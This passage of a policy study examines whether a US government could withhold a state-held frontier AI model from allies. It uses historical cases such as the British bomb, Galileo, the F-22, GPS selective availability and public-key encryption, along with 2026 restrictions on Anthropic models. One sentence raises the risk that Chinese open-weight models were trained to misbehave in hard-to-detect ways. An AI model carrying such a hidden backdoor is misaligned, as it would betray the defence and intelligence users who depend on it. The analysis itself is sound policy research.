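Atoms for Peace worked as well as it did partly because fissile material is hard to make and easy to count. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and its inspectors can check whether a country's fuel rods are all where they should be. But inspectors cannot verify that a foreign ministry has not made a second copy of a model's weights. AI's nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip, which is physical, expensive and made by few companies. Chip controls are better at stopping a country from training a frontier model than from running stolen weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips.

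A reactor is also easier to separate from a bomb than a general model's useful skills are from its dangerous ones. A country with a power reactor still needs a plant to extract plutonium or enrich uranium further before it can build a bomb, and such plants are costly and often difficult to hide. The United States could therefore export reactors and try to withhold those plants. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can find them for the bank or for a thief, and Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 also blocked some harmless coding work. Other abilities may be easier to separate. A model trained without detailed virology data, for example, could still write good legal contracts.

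Hosting a model for users is more like supplying nuclear fuel than selling a reactor, because the users have to keep coming back. Taiwan's case suggests that such dependence can give a supplier real influence. Nuclear fuel gave suppliers this influence because few countries could make it and most of those eventually agreed on export rules. But an ally that loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese open-weight one. For hosted access to give as much leverage, the state's model would have to be much better than any alternative, or its rivals would have to keep their weights private too.

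A lead also lasts less time in AI. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, while open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. Eisenhower's argument that a shrinking lead should be exchanged for influence would therefore be more persuasive to the holder of a frontier model, who would have less time to make the exchange.

The legal monopoly lasted eight years while demand was weak, so it does not show that a government could resist strong demand for that long. General Electric and Westinghouse needed persuading about nuclear power, while in 2026 American companies were complaining within days about losing models they already used. A state-held model could also be useful as soon as it was finished, with no power station to build first. But the nuclear case suggests that the government itself may want to share, a possibility that a study of outside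 pressure could miss. A president who held the best model in the world would have Eisenhower's reasons to offer it to others: prestige, exports, closer alliances and the chance to do so before a rival did.

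## What do allies do when the United States refuses them a strategic technology?

The United States has refused Britain its nuclear secrets, denied Europe any control over GPS, and declined to sell Japan its best fighter aircraft. All three set out to build their own. The United States eventually shared its bomb designs with Britain and reached an agreement with Europe on its navigation system, but Japan never got the aircraft.

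### Britain and the bomb

Britain had an unusually good claim to American nuclear technology. Its scientists had shown in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and about two dozen of them later worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that the two countries would keep cooperating after the war. But they kept the agreement secret, someone in Washington misfiled the American copy, and Congress passed the 1946 Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that it would not have passed if he had known about the wartime agreements.

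In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had already said he wanted one with a British flag on it, so that his successors would not be lectured by Americans as he had been.

Britain also tried bargaining. Britain and the United States had jointly bought up uranium from the Belgian Congo, and the American weapons programme was short of it. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have all of the Congo's output for two years and gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb. In return, American officials agreed to share information on nine subjects, which did not include weapon design. In 1949 the two governments discussed a much closer partnership, but the talks failed after British police arrested the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs in February 1950.

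Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, seven years after the first American test. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the previous government had spent about £100 million on the project without Parliament realising. Within a month of the British test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device about 400 times as powerful as Britain's bomb. Washington still did not share its designs, but a 1954 change in the law let officials tell allies roughly how big and heavy American weapons were, so that they could plan to use them.

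The policy changed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Later that month President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Congress changed it in July 1958, after Britain had waited 12 years, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

Sputnik best explains the timing of Eisenhower's promise. He made it two weeks before Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test, so that test cannot have prompted it. But Britain benefited because of its own programme. The new law let the US government share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" by themselves, and only Britain qualified. France tested a bomb in 1960 and still got no comparable help, so building a bomb independently was not enough. American officials also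 had to trust the ally and want something from it.

The rule meant that an ally had to build a bomb before Washington would help it with one. A similar rule for AI would give every excluded ally a reason to train its own frontier model.

Besides costing £100 million, Britain's hurry to build contributed to an accident in October 1957, when one of the reactors that made its plutonium caught fire and spread radioactive material over northern England. Macmillan suppressed the full report, partly because he feared it would damage the talks with Eisenhower. The 1958 agreement still left Britain dependent on the United States. Britain soon gave up its own long-range missile and planned to buy an American one called Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962. Macmillan had to fly to the Bahamas to ask President Kennedy for a replacement.

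This is the closest of the three historical cases to a state-held AI, because the American government owned the technology and no company was pressing to sell it to foreigners. The main difference is that a 1945 bomb design was still worth having in 1958, while a frontier model can fall behind in months.

### Galileo

The US military runs GPS and can degrade or jam the public signal in a war zone. In 1999 the European Commission proposed Galileo, a satellite navigation system under civilian control. The Commission wanted independence from American control of GPS, but also jobs and a share of the market for receivers.

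Several governments, including Germany's and Britain's, doubted that Galileo was worth the money. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defense ministers objecting to it. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo, Europeans would become vassals of the United States. In March 2002 transport ministers approved €450 million for development. The American objection may well have helped the project's supporters.

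Wolfowitz was concerned that Europe planned to broadcast Galileo's encrypted signal in the same part of the spectrum as a new military GPS signal. In a war, American forces would then have been unable to jam Galileo without also jamming their own signal. In June 2004 the two sides reached an agreement under which Europe moved its signal, and the United States dropped its opposition and agreed to make future civilian GPS signals work with Galileo's. Europe secured this agreement before it had launched a single Galileo satellite, when it had approved funding and a plan that would cause problems for the American military.

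Galileo took much longer, entering service in December 2016, 17 years after the Commission's proposal and eight years later than planned. By then it had cost about €10 billion. Private investors were supposed to pay for much of it, but talks with them collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. China joined the project in 2003 and promised €200 million, then concentrated on building its own system.

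Some excluded allies give up on building their own version. In 2018 the EU told Britain that after Brexit it could no longer help develop Galileo's encrypted service, although Britain had helped pay for the system. The British government announced that it would build an alternative, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the plan two years later.

### Japan and the F-22

Congress banned exports of the F-22 in 1997 to protect its stealth technology. Japan wanted to buy the F-22 in the following decade to replace its ageing F-4 fighters. In 2009 Senator Daniel Inouye estimated that export versions would cost Japan about $250 million each. Congress allowed the Pentagon to study such a version, but the Pentagon had already decided to end production.

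In 2011 Japan chose the F-35, which the United States had designed with foreign buyers in mind. Japan also built an experimental stealth aircraft, the X-2, for about ¥39 billion, and flew it in 2016. In 2018 Lockheed Martin was preparing to offer Japan a cross between the F-22 and the F-35. This suggests that the prospect of a Japanese fighter had made the company more flexible, although it also wanted the sale and would have needed Washington's permission. Japan instead agreed in 2022 to develop a fighter with Britain and Italy, which they hope to have in service by 2035, almost 30 years after Japan first showed interest in the F-22. Development will cost tens of billions of dollars.

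Japan never persuaded the United States to sell it the F-22. It had less reason to keep asking once it could buy the F-35, which was good enough for most of what it wanted.

### June 2026

The US government's restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreigners, allied or not. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first real use of what some in Europe had called a "kill switch".

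Keir Starmer's government spent the next weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article cites a Telegraph report in which a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption, and Britain did not get one. The British government denied that it had asked for an exemption. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed for the models' return without asking for special treatment.

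The Next Web also describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain that had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few can have depended on it much. The alarm was mostly about future shutdowns. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure relies on one supplier. He told reporters that the shutdown showed the need to "build out and diversify", and said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

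The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France from 15 June. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that diplomats discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner. The partners could have been countries or companies. But RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the restriction when they met the heads of the AI companies, and reached no firm conclusion.

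Before the shutdown, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries. Because Lutnick's partial exemption covered only American institutions and their foreign employees, a British engineer working for an approved American company could use Mythos 5 before a British company could. Most allied users had to wait until the government lifted the controls for everyone, as insiders quoted by The Next Web had predicted. There is little sign that it did so for the allies' sake.

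In an interview covered in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Trump said the problem was that "we are leading everybody by a lot", and that Europe was losing its way. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said strategic partners should help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

### The EU waits for Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been trying to get Mythos since before the shutdown. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission demanding access for the agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of short notice. At the end of the month, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar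 with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The US government imposed its restriction less than two weeks later.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September. The Commission confirmed the agency's access on the 10th, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, five months after Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos. By contrast, ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. ENISA's access did not include Mythos 5.1, the latest version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, so European officials were level with Anthropic's American partners only briefly, if at all.

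The EU had an unusual source of pressure in its AI Act, which gave the Commission enforceable powers over the providers of general-purpose models from 2 August. A Commission spokesperson had said in the spring that it would use these powers to get access to Mythos "if needed", as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access five weeks after the powers took effect, but the Commission has not said whether they were the reason.

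The delay is only partly evidence about the US government. Anthropic chose its own partners in April and May, and no published account shows how much of the later delay Washington caused. The AI Act would also be much less useful against a state-held model. Anthropic wants to sell to Europeans, so it has to obey their law, but a US government project with no European customers could ignore the Commission.

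### Britain's testers lose their early access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing leading American models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared them with partners. A British official confirmed the report, and Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1.

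The official also said that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with the case of Fable 5, which British testers had examined at length before its launch. The claim could still be true if US agencies had always tested models first and nobody had recorded the order of testing.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, 17 days after the request became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story with no comment from the White House or the companies. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

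Britain succeeded here after getting nowhere in June. This time it wanted access only for a few dozen government testers, who present a smaller risk than every user in the country. AISI is also useful to the United States because its skilled staff look for weaknesses in American models, and no other US ally has a testing body as well funded. The US government had only ever asked for a delay, so it lost little by giving way once its own agencies had finished.

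### What does Pax Silica cover?

Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, is the closest thing allies have to a written promise. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, when no customer anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

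The declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, lists "frontier foundation models" among the areas where members might work together. Members also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The text does not define a trusted partner, set a deadline or provide any remedy for a member that loses access, so the June restriction was compatible with it. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes criticism that the partnership is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he still thinks it is better placed than the alternatives.

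Ten members, including the United States, went further on 15 November with the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on what they need to protect, including software, knowledge and manufacturing methods whose theft could help a hostile country, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). This would presumably include model weights. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and supply chain security, and stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to new technology.

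This declaration creates no treaty-like obligations either, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. Its commitments to protect technology are more detailed than anything it offers on access. The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but the money is for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, not access to AI models, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it had become available. As of early December 2026, no ally is publicly known to have a legal guarantee of access to an American frontier model.

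### Bargaining with chips, minerals and bases

Some allies control things that American AI developers need. The Netherlands could in theory block sales of ASML's chip-printing machines until it got access to a model. But the machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. A halt in sales would also hurt TSMC in Taiwan and eventually everyone who buys chips, including Europeans. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe weakens its own position by lacking a cohesive semiconductor policy. The Netherlands and Taiwan, the two places with the most leverage over chips, did not sign Washington's newest agreement, the San Francisco Declaration.

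Minerals have the best historical record as a bargaining tool. Britain got a small concession for its Congo uranium in 1948, but it lost much of its leverage when the Americans found other supplies. An ally that sells a scarce mineral today would similarly have to bargain before new mines opened elsewhere.

The Emirates can offer land, electricity and money for data centres. This gives them influence over how much computing power American companies have, but owning a data centre does not give a country the model that runs in it. The US government would also be unlikely to put the weights of a state-held model in a foreign data centre, where the host could seize the machines.

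Allies find it harder to threaten to withdraw intelligence or military bases. Britain shared signals intelligence with the United States throughout the period when the Americans excluded it from nuclear cooperation, and it hosted American bombers from 1948. Neither contribution got Britain the bomb designs, because it valued the American presence too much to threaten to end it. An ally can offer new help more easily than it can withdraw help it already provides, as AISI's testing suggests.

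### Can an ally afford sovereign AI?

Sovereign AI means AI capacity that a country controls and no foreign government can switch off. Britain has a £500 million public fund for home-grown developers, and private investors are putting together a further £1 billion for infrastructure, according to The Next Web. A group of companies including the arms makers BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", RUSI reports. The European Commission has proposed measures for European chips, cloud computing and AI tools.

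Belfield's upper estimates of the cost of a frontier training run, $100 million in 2025 and $100 billion within a decade, give a rough idea of what these sums could buy. They imply that the cost doubles about once a year. The table assumes, as Belfield does, that the computing cluster costs ten times as much as the run.

| Year | Cost of one frontier run | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $100 million | $1 billion |
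| 2026 | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 2027 | $400 million | $4 billion |
| 2028 | $800 million | $8 billion |
| 2029 | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |

Britain's public and private money comes to about $2 billion. If all of it went to one developer, which is not the plan, it could pay for a frontier cluster in 2026 but only half of one in 2027. The £500 million fund alone could not have bought a frontier cluster even in 2025.

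Britain could spend less by renting chips and paying only for the training run. But if it rented them from an American cloud company, Washington could switch them off, so Britain would still depend on the United States. It could also settle for a model somewhat behind the frontier, as most Chinese developers have had to. On the trend in the table, an ally aiming to be a year behind would need half the budget. Such a model might be good enough for running hospitals and drafting laws, but it would be less useful for finding software flaws before an attacker with a better model does.

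Galileo cost several times as much as Britain's AI funding, but its backers spread the cost over 17 years, and a navigation satellite works for a decade or more. An ally would have to pay for a new frontier model every year or so, so it could pay to reach the frontier once and still fall behind. Britain faced a similar risk after testing its first atomic bomb in 1952, and avoided falling behind largely because the Americans resumed nuclear cooperation.

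### Middle powers together

Countries can share the cost, as Canada has proposed. If the six G7 members other than the United States each raised as much as Britain, they would have $12 billion together. On the figures above, that would pay for a frontier cluster in 2028 but not in 2029. Because costs keep doubling, six times the money would let them afford a frontier cluster for only about two and a half years longer than Britain could alone.

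Companies have also begun to combine. Canada's Cohere bought the German developer Aleph Alpha in early 2026, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said before the G7 summit that he wanted to extend its partnerships to every member country. Joint projects can be slow, however. Galileo's members disagreed for years over money and contracts, and a similar dispute among six governments over where to put a data centre could leave a frontier model out of date before it was built. Members would also have to decide who could use the model and whether any member could veto its release. An ally could end up depending on its partners as much as it had on Washington, as Britain discovered with Galileo.

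Most governments seem to be combining these options. A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that they plan to join Pax Silica and work with American companies where they can, and "build around what we can't".

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models are the only option an ally can get within days and for almost nothing. Once an ally has the weights, it can keep using them whatever Washington or Beijing does next. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and its national AI programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, according to RUSI. The Pax Silica declaration commits members to networks and data centres "free from control" by countries of concern, but a Chinese model on a Singaporean server arguably meets that requirement.

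Relying on Chinese open-weight models has drawbacks. The best ones trail American models by months, and by more at exploiting software flaws. A developer could have trained a model to behave badly in ways that are hard to detect, which matters most in defence and intelligence work, where allies would most miss an American model. Allies would also have no right to the weights of future models, which a Chinese developer could stop publishing.

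Switching to Chinese models is a stronger threat than the other options, though, because an ally can do it at once, and every ally that switches makes it harder for the administration to get other countries to build on American AI. RUSI expects restrictions to push developing countries in particular towards Chinese models. Like the same threat from domestic firms, the threat would be weakest if the state-held model were far ahead of anything China had published.

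### When has allied pressure worked?

| What the ally wanted | How long it took | What seems to have changed American policy |
|---|---|---|
| British access to bomb designs | 12 years | Sputnik, then British progress as a condition |
| American acceptance of Galileo | Two and a half years from Wolfowitz's letter | European funding and a clash of frequencies |
| Japanese purchase of the F-22 | Never happened | Nothing |
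| British exemption, June 2026 | Never happened; everyone regained access after 18 days | Anthropic's repair |
| ENISA's access to Mythos | Five months | Unclear |
| AISI's early testing | 17 days after the request became public | Perhaps lobbying, for a cheap concession |

Complaints alone have achieved little. Washington moved fastest when the ally wanted something small or when refusing would cause the Pentagon a problem of its own, and slowly when the ally wanted the technology itself. Britain needed both an independent programme and a shock from a common enemy before Washington agreed to share.

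A US government could therefore probably withhold any particular model from its allies until the model was out of date. Even the five months that ENISA waited is a large part of a frontier model's useful life. But the government would have to withhold each later model too, and each refusal would give allies another reason to fund their own models or adopt China's. Allies' own projects are hard to stop once they have money and staff. Japan, for example, is still developing its fighter more than a decade after it chose the F-35.

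Allies would have more influence before a state project finished its model, because the project would still need their chips and money. They would be wise to get any promise of access written into a treaty or a statute, because Britain once had a promise from an American president, and Congress passed a law that overrode it without knowing that it existed.

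## Which other state technologies stayed closed, and which were opened?

The United States shared its submarine reactor technology with only one ally, Britain, for 63 years, and British intelligence kept its discovery of public-key encryption secret for more than two decades. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal after ten years, and since the 1990s it has let American companies sell increasingly sharp satellite photographs.

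### Submarine reactors

A nuclear reactor needs no air and very little fuel, so a submarine powered by one can stay underwater for months. The US Navy sent the first nuclear submarine to sea in 1955. Under the 1958 agreement with Britain, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, the US government authorised the sale of one complete propulsion plant, along with the classified information Britain needed to build and run more like it. The plant went into Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought.

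No other country got this help until September 2021, when the United States, Britain and Australia announced the AUKUS security partnership. In the White House's *Background Press Call on AUKUS* (2021), an anonymous senior official described the technology as "extremely sensitive" and the offer to Australia as "a one-off". Australia plans to buy three second-hand American submarines from 2032, according to Space War's *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year*. Their reactors are sealed and should not need refuelling, so Australia can use them without learning to make the fuel.

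Four years after the "one-off", the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) announced that the United States had approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and would work with Seoul on ways to find fuel. The same document lists $150 billion of Korean investment in shipbuilding, which may have helped secure the approval, though the document doesn't link the two. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that a year later Seoul still had no American fuel and the foreign ministry had taken part in only one vice-ministerial consultation.

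Hardly anyone outside navies has wanted a ship's reactor. The US government built a nuclear-powered merchant ship, the Savannah, and retired it after about a decade because it cost too much to run. Voters and domestic firms therefore had little reason to press for release, and the pressure came from a few allied governments. The United States kept its designs closed even though secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union, France, China and India from building their own nuclear submarines.

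### Public-key encryption

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages traditionally had to agree on a key beforehand. By the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to distribute all the keys they needed. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He came across a wartime American report about a telephone on which the listener adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper hears only noise, although the speaker and the listener have never shared a secret. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he proved in a few minutes that written messages could be protected in a similar way. He set out the proof in a classified report in January 1970, but could not find a practical method.

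Clifford Cocks found a method overnight in 1973, six weeks after joining GCHQ. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and sends out their product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N* and sends the remainder after dividing by *N*. With the primes 3 and 5, *N* is 15 and the message 7 becomes 13. Someone who knows the primes can work out from 13 that the message leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5, and the only such number below 15 is 7. An eavesdropper has to find the primes from *N*, which is easy for 15 but impractically slow when *N* has hundreds of digits.

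Anyone who knew some number theory could have had the same idea, and others soon did. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a method that Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson had also found. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a close relative of Cocks's method in April 1977. GCHQ had Cocks's method to itself for less than three and a half years, but kept it secret for another 20.

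Ellis attributes the silence to the professional custom that cryptographers reveal secrets only when they can gain nothing more by keeping them. But GCHQ had gained very little from this one. Cocks told *Chalkdust* (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*) that the agency shared the idea with allied intelligence services but decided that the special hardware would be too slow and expensive. He had no idea how important the method would become, and learned that outsiders had found it when he read a magazine over lunch. GCHQ finally disclosed the work in 1997, partly because Cocks was about to give a talk on the subject and expected awkward questions. Ellis died a few days before his history came out (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*).

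GCHQ faced no public demand to release public-key encryption, because nobody outside knew such a method existed until 1976, and after that they had their own version. The public probably lost little in those few years, since civilian computers were slow too. The loss would have been much larger if GCHQ had still been the only holder in the 1990s. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* points out that secure banking and online shopping depend on public-key encryption. Companies would have had to do without it, unaware that a solution existed.

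### The deliberate error in GPS

The Pentagon started the GPS programme in 1973 and declared the system fully operational in 1995, after spending $8 billion. A GPS receiver times the signals from several satellites to work out its distance from each one, and so its position. President Reagan promised civilians access to the system in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course.

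The military worried that enemies would use the civilian signal to aim weapons, so it added an error called selective availability. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong times and orbits, so a civilian receiver's position could be off by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers held a code that removed the error. According to the *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, which officials prepared in 2000, the Pentagon turned the error on in March 1990. It turned the error off that September, before the Gulf War, because American forces had too few military receivers and were relying on civilian ones. It restored the error the following July.

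Civilian agencies were working on ways around the error. The Coast Guard began continuous public broadcasts of GPS corrections from Montauk Point, New York, on 15 August 1990, as MarineLink recounts. That was less than five months after the Pentagon had introduced the error. A receiver whose position has been precisely surveyed can measure the current error in the satellite signals. It broadcasts that error, and nearby receivers subtract it. By March 1999 the Coast Guard was offering accuracy of 10 metres along the coasts of the continental United States, on the Great Lakes and on much of the Mississippi. The Federal Aviation Administration was building a similar system for aircraft, and private companies sold corrections in most populated parts of the world.

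The federal government was thus paying both to create the error and to remove it. The Coast Guard had to keep ships from running aground, and a position that could be wrong by 100 metres was no use in a narrow channel.

Defence officials still thought the deliberate error worthwhile. They argued that most enemies would use the plain civilian signal because corrections took more effort and skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) disagreed. Its committee noted that a correction station was small, took less than an hour to set up, and could broadcast in bursts too short and faint to find easily. An enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could surely run one. The Russian navigation system, GLONASS, had no deliberate error, and even the degraded GPS signal, accurate to 100 metres,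 was good enough for attacking a city. The National Research Council recommended setting the error to zero immediately and jamming the civilian signal locally in wartime.

The Pentagon kept the error for another five years while a GPS industry grew. By 1995 civilian users outnumbered military ones by ten to one. By 2000 there were more than 4 million users, and the government expected annual sales to double in three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000). Users could see the effects of the error, which could place a car on the wrong street or make it impossible to tell which of two parallel motorways it was on.

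In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the deliberate error in civilian GPS signals by 2006, with annual reviews from 2000. He ended it after the first review, at midnight on 1 May 2000. The table gives the distance from the true location within which a receiver's reported position fell about 95 percent of the time.

| Receiver | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian, official figure | 100 m | 20 m |
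| Survey-quality, measured in Kentucky | 45 m | 6.3 m |
| Civilian with corrections | 1 to 7 m | Much the same |
| Military, specified accuracy | 21 m | 21 m |

The official figures come from *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* and the Kentucky measurements from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. In Kentucky, the area of uncertainty around the receiver's position shrank by a factor of about 50. A hiker's receiver would have improved less because, unlike the Kentucky equipment, it could not correct for distortion in the upper atmosphere. Even before Selective Availability ended, a civilian who paid for corrections could get a more accurate position than a soldier using the military signal alone.

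In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton said that the defense secretary had recommended ending the deliberate error in GPS signals, that doing so would have "minimal impact on national security", and that the military had shown it could deny GPS in one region without affecting the rest of the world. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) lists theories that the administration timed the change to undermine Galileo, win an argument over radio frequencies or help Al Gore's presidential campaign. It also offers the possibility that the military's review found the error useless. This fits the evidence best, since the National Research Council had reached the same conclusion in 1995. Business interests may explain why Clinton had promised to end the error, but the Pentagon could agree more easily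 once it had regional jamming as a replacement.

According to Aviation Today, the Pentagon was understood to have reserved the right to bring the error back. Manufacturers objected because they would have to keep correction software in aviation equipment and test it against a signal that no longer existed. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, so a later president could not restore the error on those satellites by giving an order.

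### Satellite photographs

American spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and for decades the government hid even the existence of the agency that ran them. Civilians could buy only much blurrier pictures. In 1986 France began selling images in which each pixel covered 10 metres of ground, and in the early 1990s Russia offered 2-metre images. Congress and President Clinton then let American companies apply for licences to compete. In 1999 a private American satellite, Ikonos, began taking 1-metre images.

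The US government loosened its limits on commercial satellite images as foreign competitors improved. Until 2014, it barred companies from selling images with a resolution finer than 50 centimetres. It then lowered the limit to 25 centimetres. Rules from 2020 impose the fewest conditions on companies whose images are no better than those available abroad.

The American government never opened its best satellites. In 2019 President Trump posted a picture of a damaged Iranian launch site that was far sharper than any commercial satellite image on sale, and amateur satellite-watchers quickly worked out which spy satellite had taken it. The government can also interrupt commercial sales. During the 2001 war in Afghanistan it bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's pictures of the country, and in March 2025 it briefly cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through a US government programme.

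### Where a frontier model fits

The last row of the table applies if the public knows about the model and the government keeps the weights on its own machines.

| Technology | Outcome | Civilian value | Number of users | Substitutes | Can the public see the benefit? | Can the government withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine reactors | Mostly closed since the 1950s | Very low | A few navies | Diesel submarines, or a home-built reactor | Hardly | Partly, by refusing parts and support |
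| Public-key encryption in 1973 | Secret for 24 years | Low at first, later enormous | None outside intelligence agencies | Delivering keys in advance | No | No, once others understand it |
| Accurate civilian GPS | Opened after 10 years | High | Over 4 million by 2000 | Correction services, GLONASS | Yes | At first worldwide, later only by region |
| Sharp satellite images | Opened in steps from the 1990s | High | Governments, companies and the press, later anyone with an online map | French and Russian images | Yes | Yes for new images, not for those already sold |
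| State-held frontier model | Unknown | Very high | Possibly hundreds of millions | Rival models, perhaps months behind | Yes, if people can try it or see its results | Yes for future use |

Governments kept technologies closed longest when few outsiders had a use for them or nobody knew they existed. They opened the two that had many civilian users, visible benefits and foreign or commercial substitutes. Substitutes alone don't seem to be enough. Several foreign navies built their own reactors, but the US still didn't release its designs, and GCHQ stayed silent for 20 years about methods that were publicly available.

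The military also kept an advantage in both of the technologies that were opened. It could still jam GPS in a war zone, and it still had sharper satellite images than anyone could buy. Defence officials may have accepted release because they had found a narrower way to protect what mattered to them, and public demand might have achieved less if they hadn't.

Four cases chosen for their different outcomes can't establish causes, though. GPS and satellite imagery share almost every condition in the table, so we can't tell which conditions mattered. The selection also leaves out technologies that governments have kept entirely secret. These may include some of the thousands of inventions under American secrecy orders, and might have included public-key encryption if academics had taken longer to find it. Secrecy therefore probably works more often than a list of famous cases suggests.

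A frontier model would be most like GPS in its civilian value. Almost anyone could use it, and patients, programmers and small businesses would be among those who benefit. Until it announced the model, though, the government would be in a position closer to GCHQ's in 1973.

That period would probably be short. GCHQ's secret fitted on a few pages, only a handful of people knew it, and the agency had no immediate use for it. A frontier model needs a huge data centre and a large staff, and officials would want to use it as soon as it worked. Diffie and Hellman also had to suspect that public-key encryption was possible before they could look for it, whereas AI developers already expect better models and are trying to build them.

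Even once the public knew about the model, people who wanted to use it would be worse off than GPS users were. The satellites sent their flawed signal to everyone, so the Coast Guard could measure the error and remove it, but nobody can correct a model they can't access. A civilian agency that wanted the model's abilities for hospitals or schools would have to persuade the project to share, or pay a private developer for the nearest equivalent. If the government released a deliberately weakened version instead, users would start trying to restore what it had removed, and some of them might work for other parts of the government.

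## What do proposals for AGI projects promise to share?

Proposals for international AGI projects usually promise other countries a share of the gains, while purely American plans promise less. The US-China Commission's recommendation doesn't specify who could use the result, and none of the seven safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a US-run project concerns sharing. No proposal covered here guarantees outsiders a copy of the model's weights.

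### Why promise anything?

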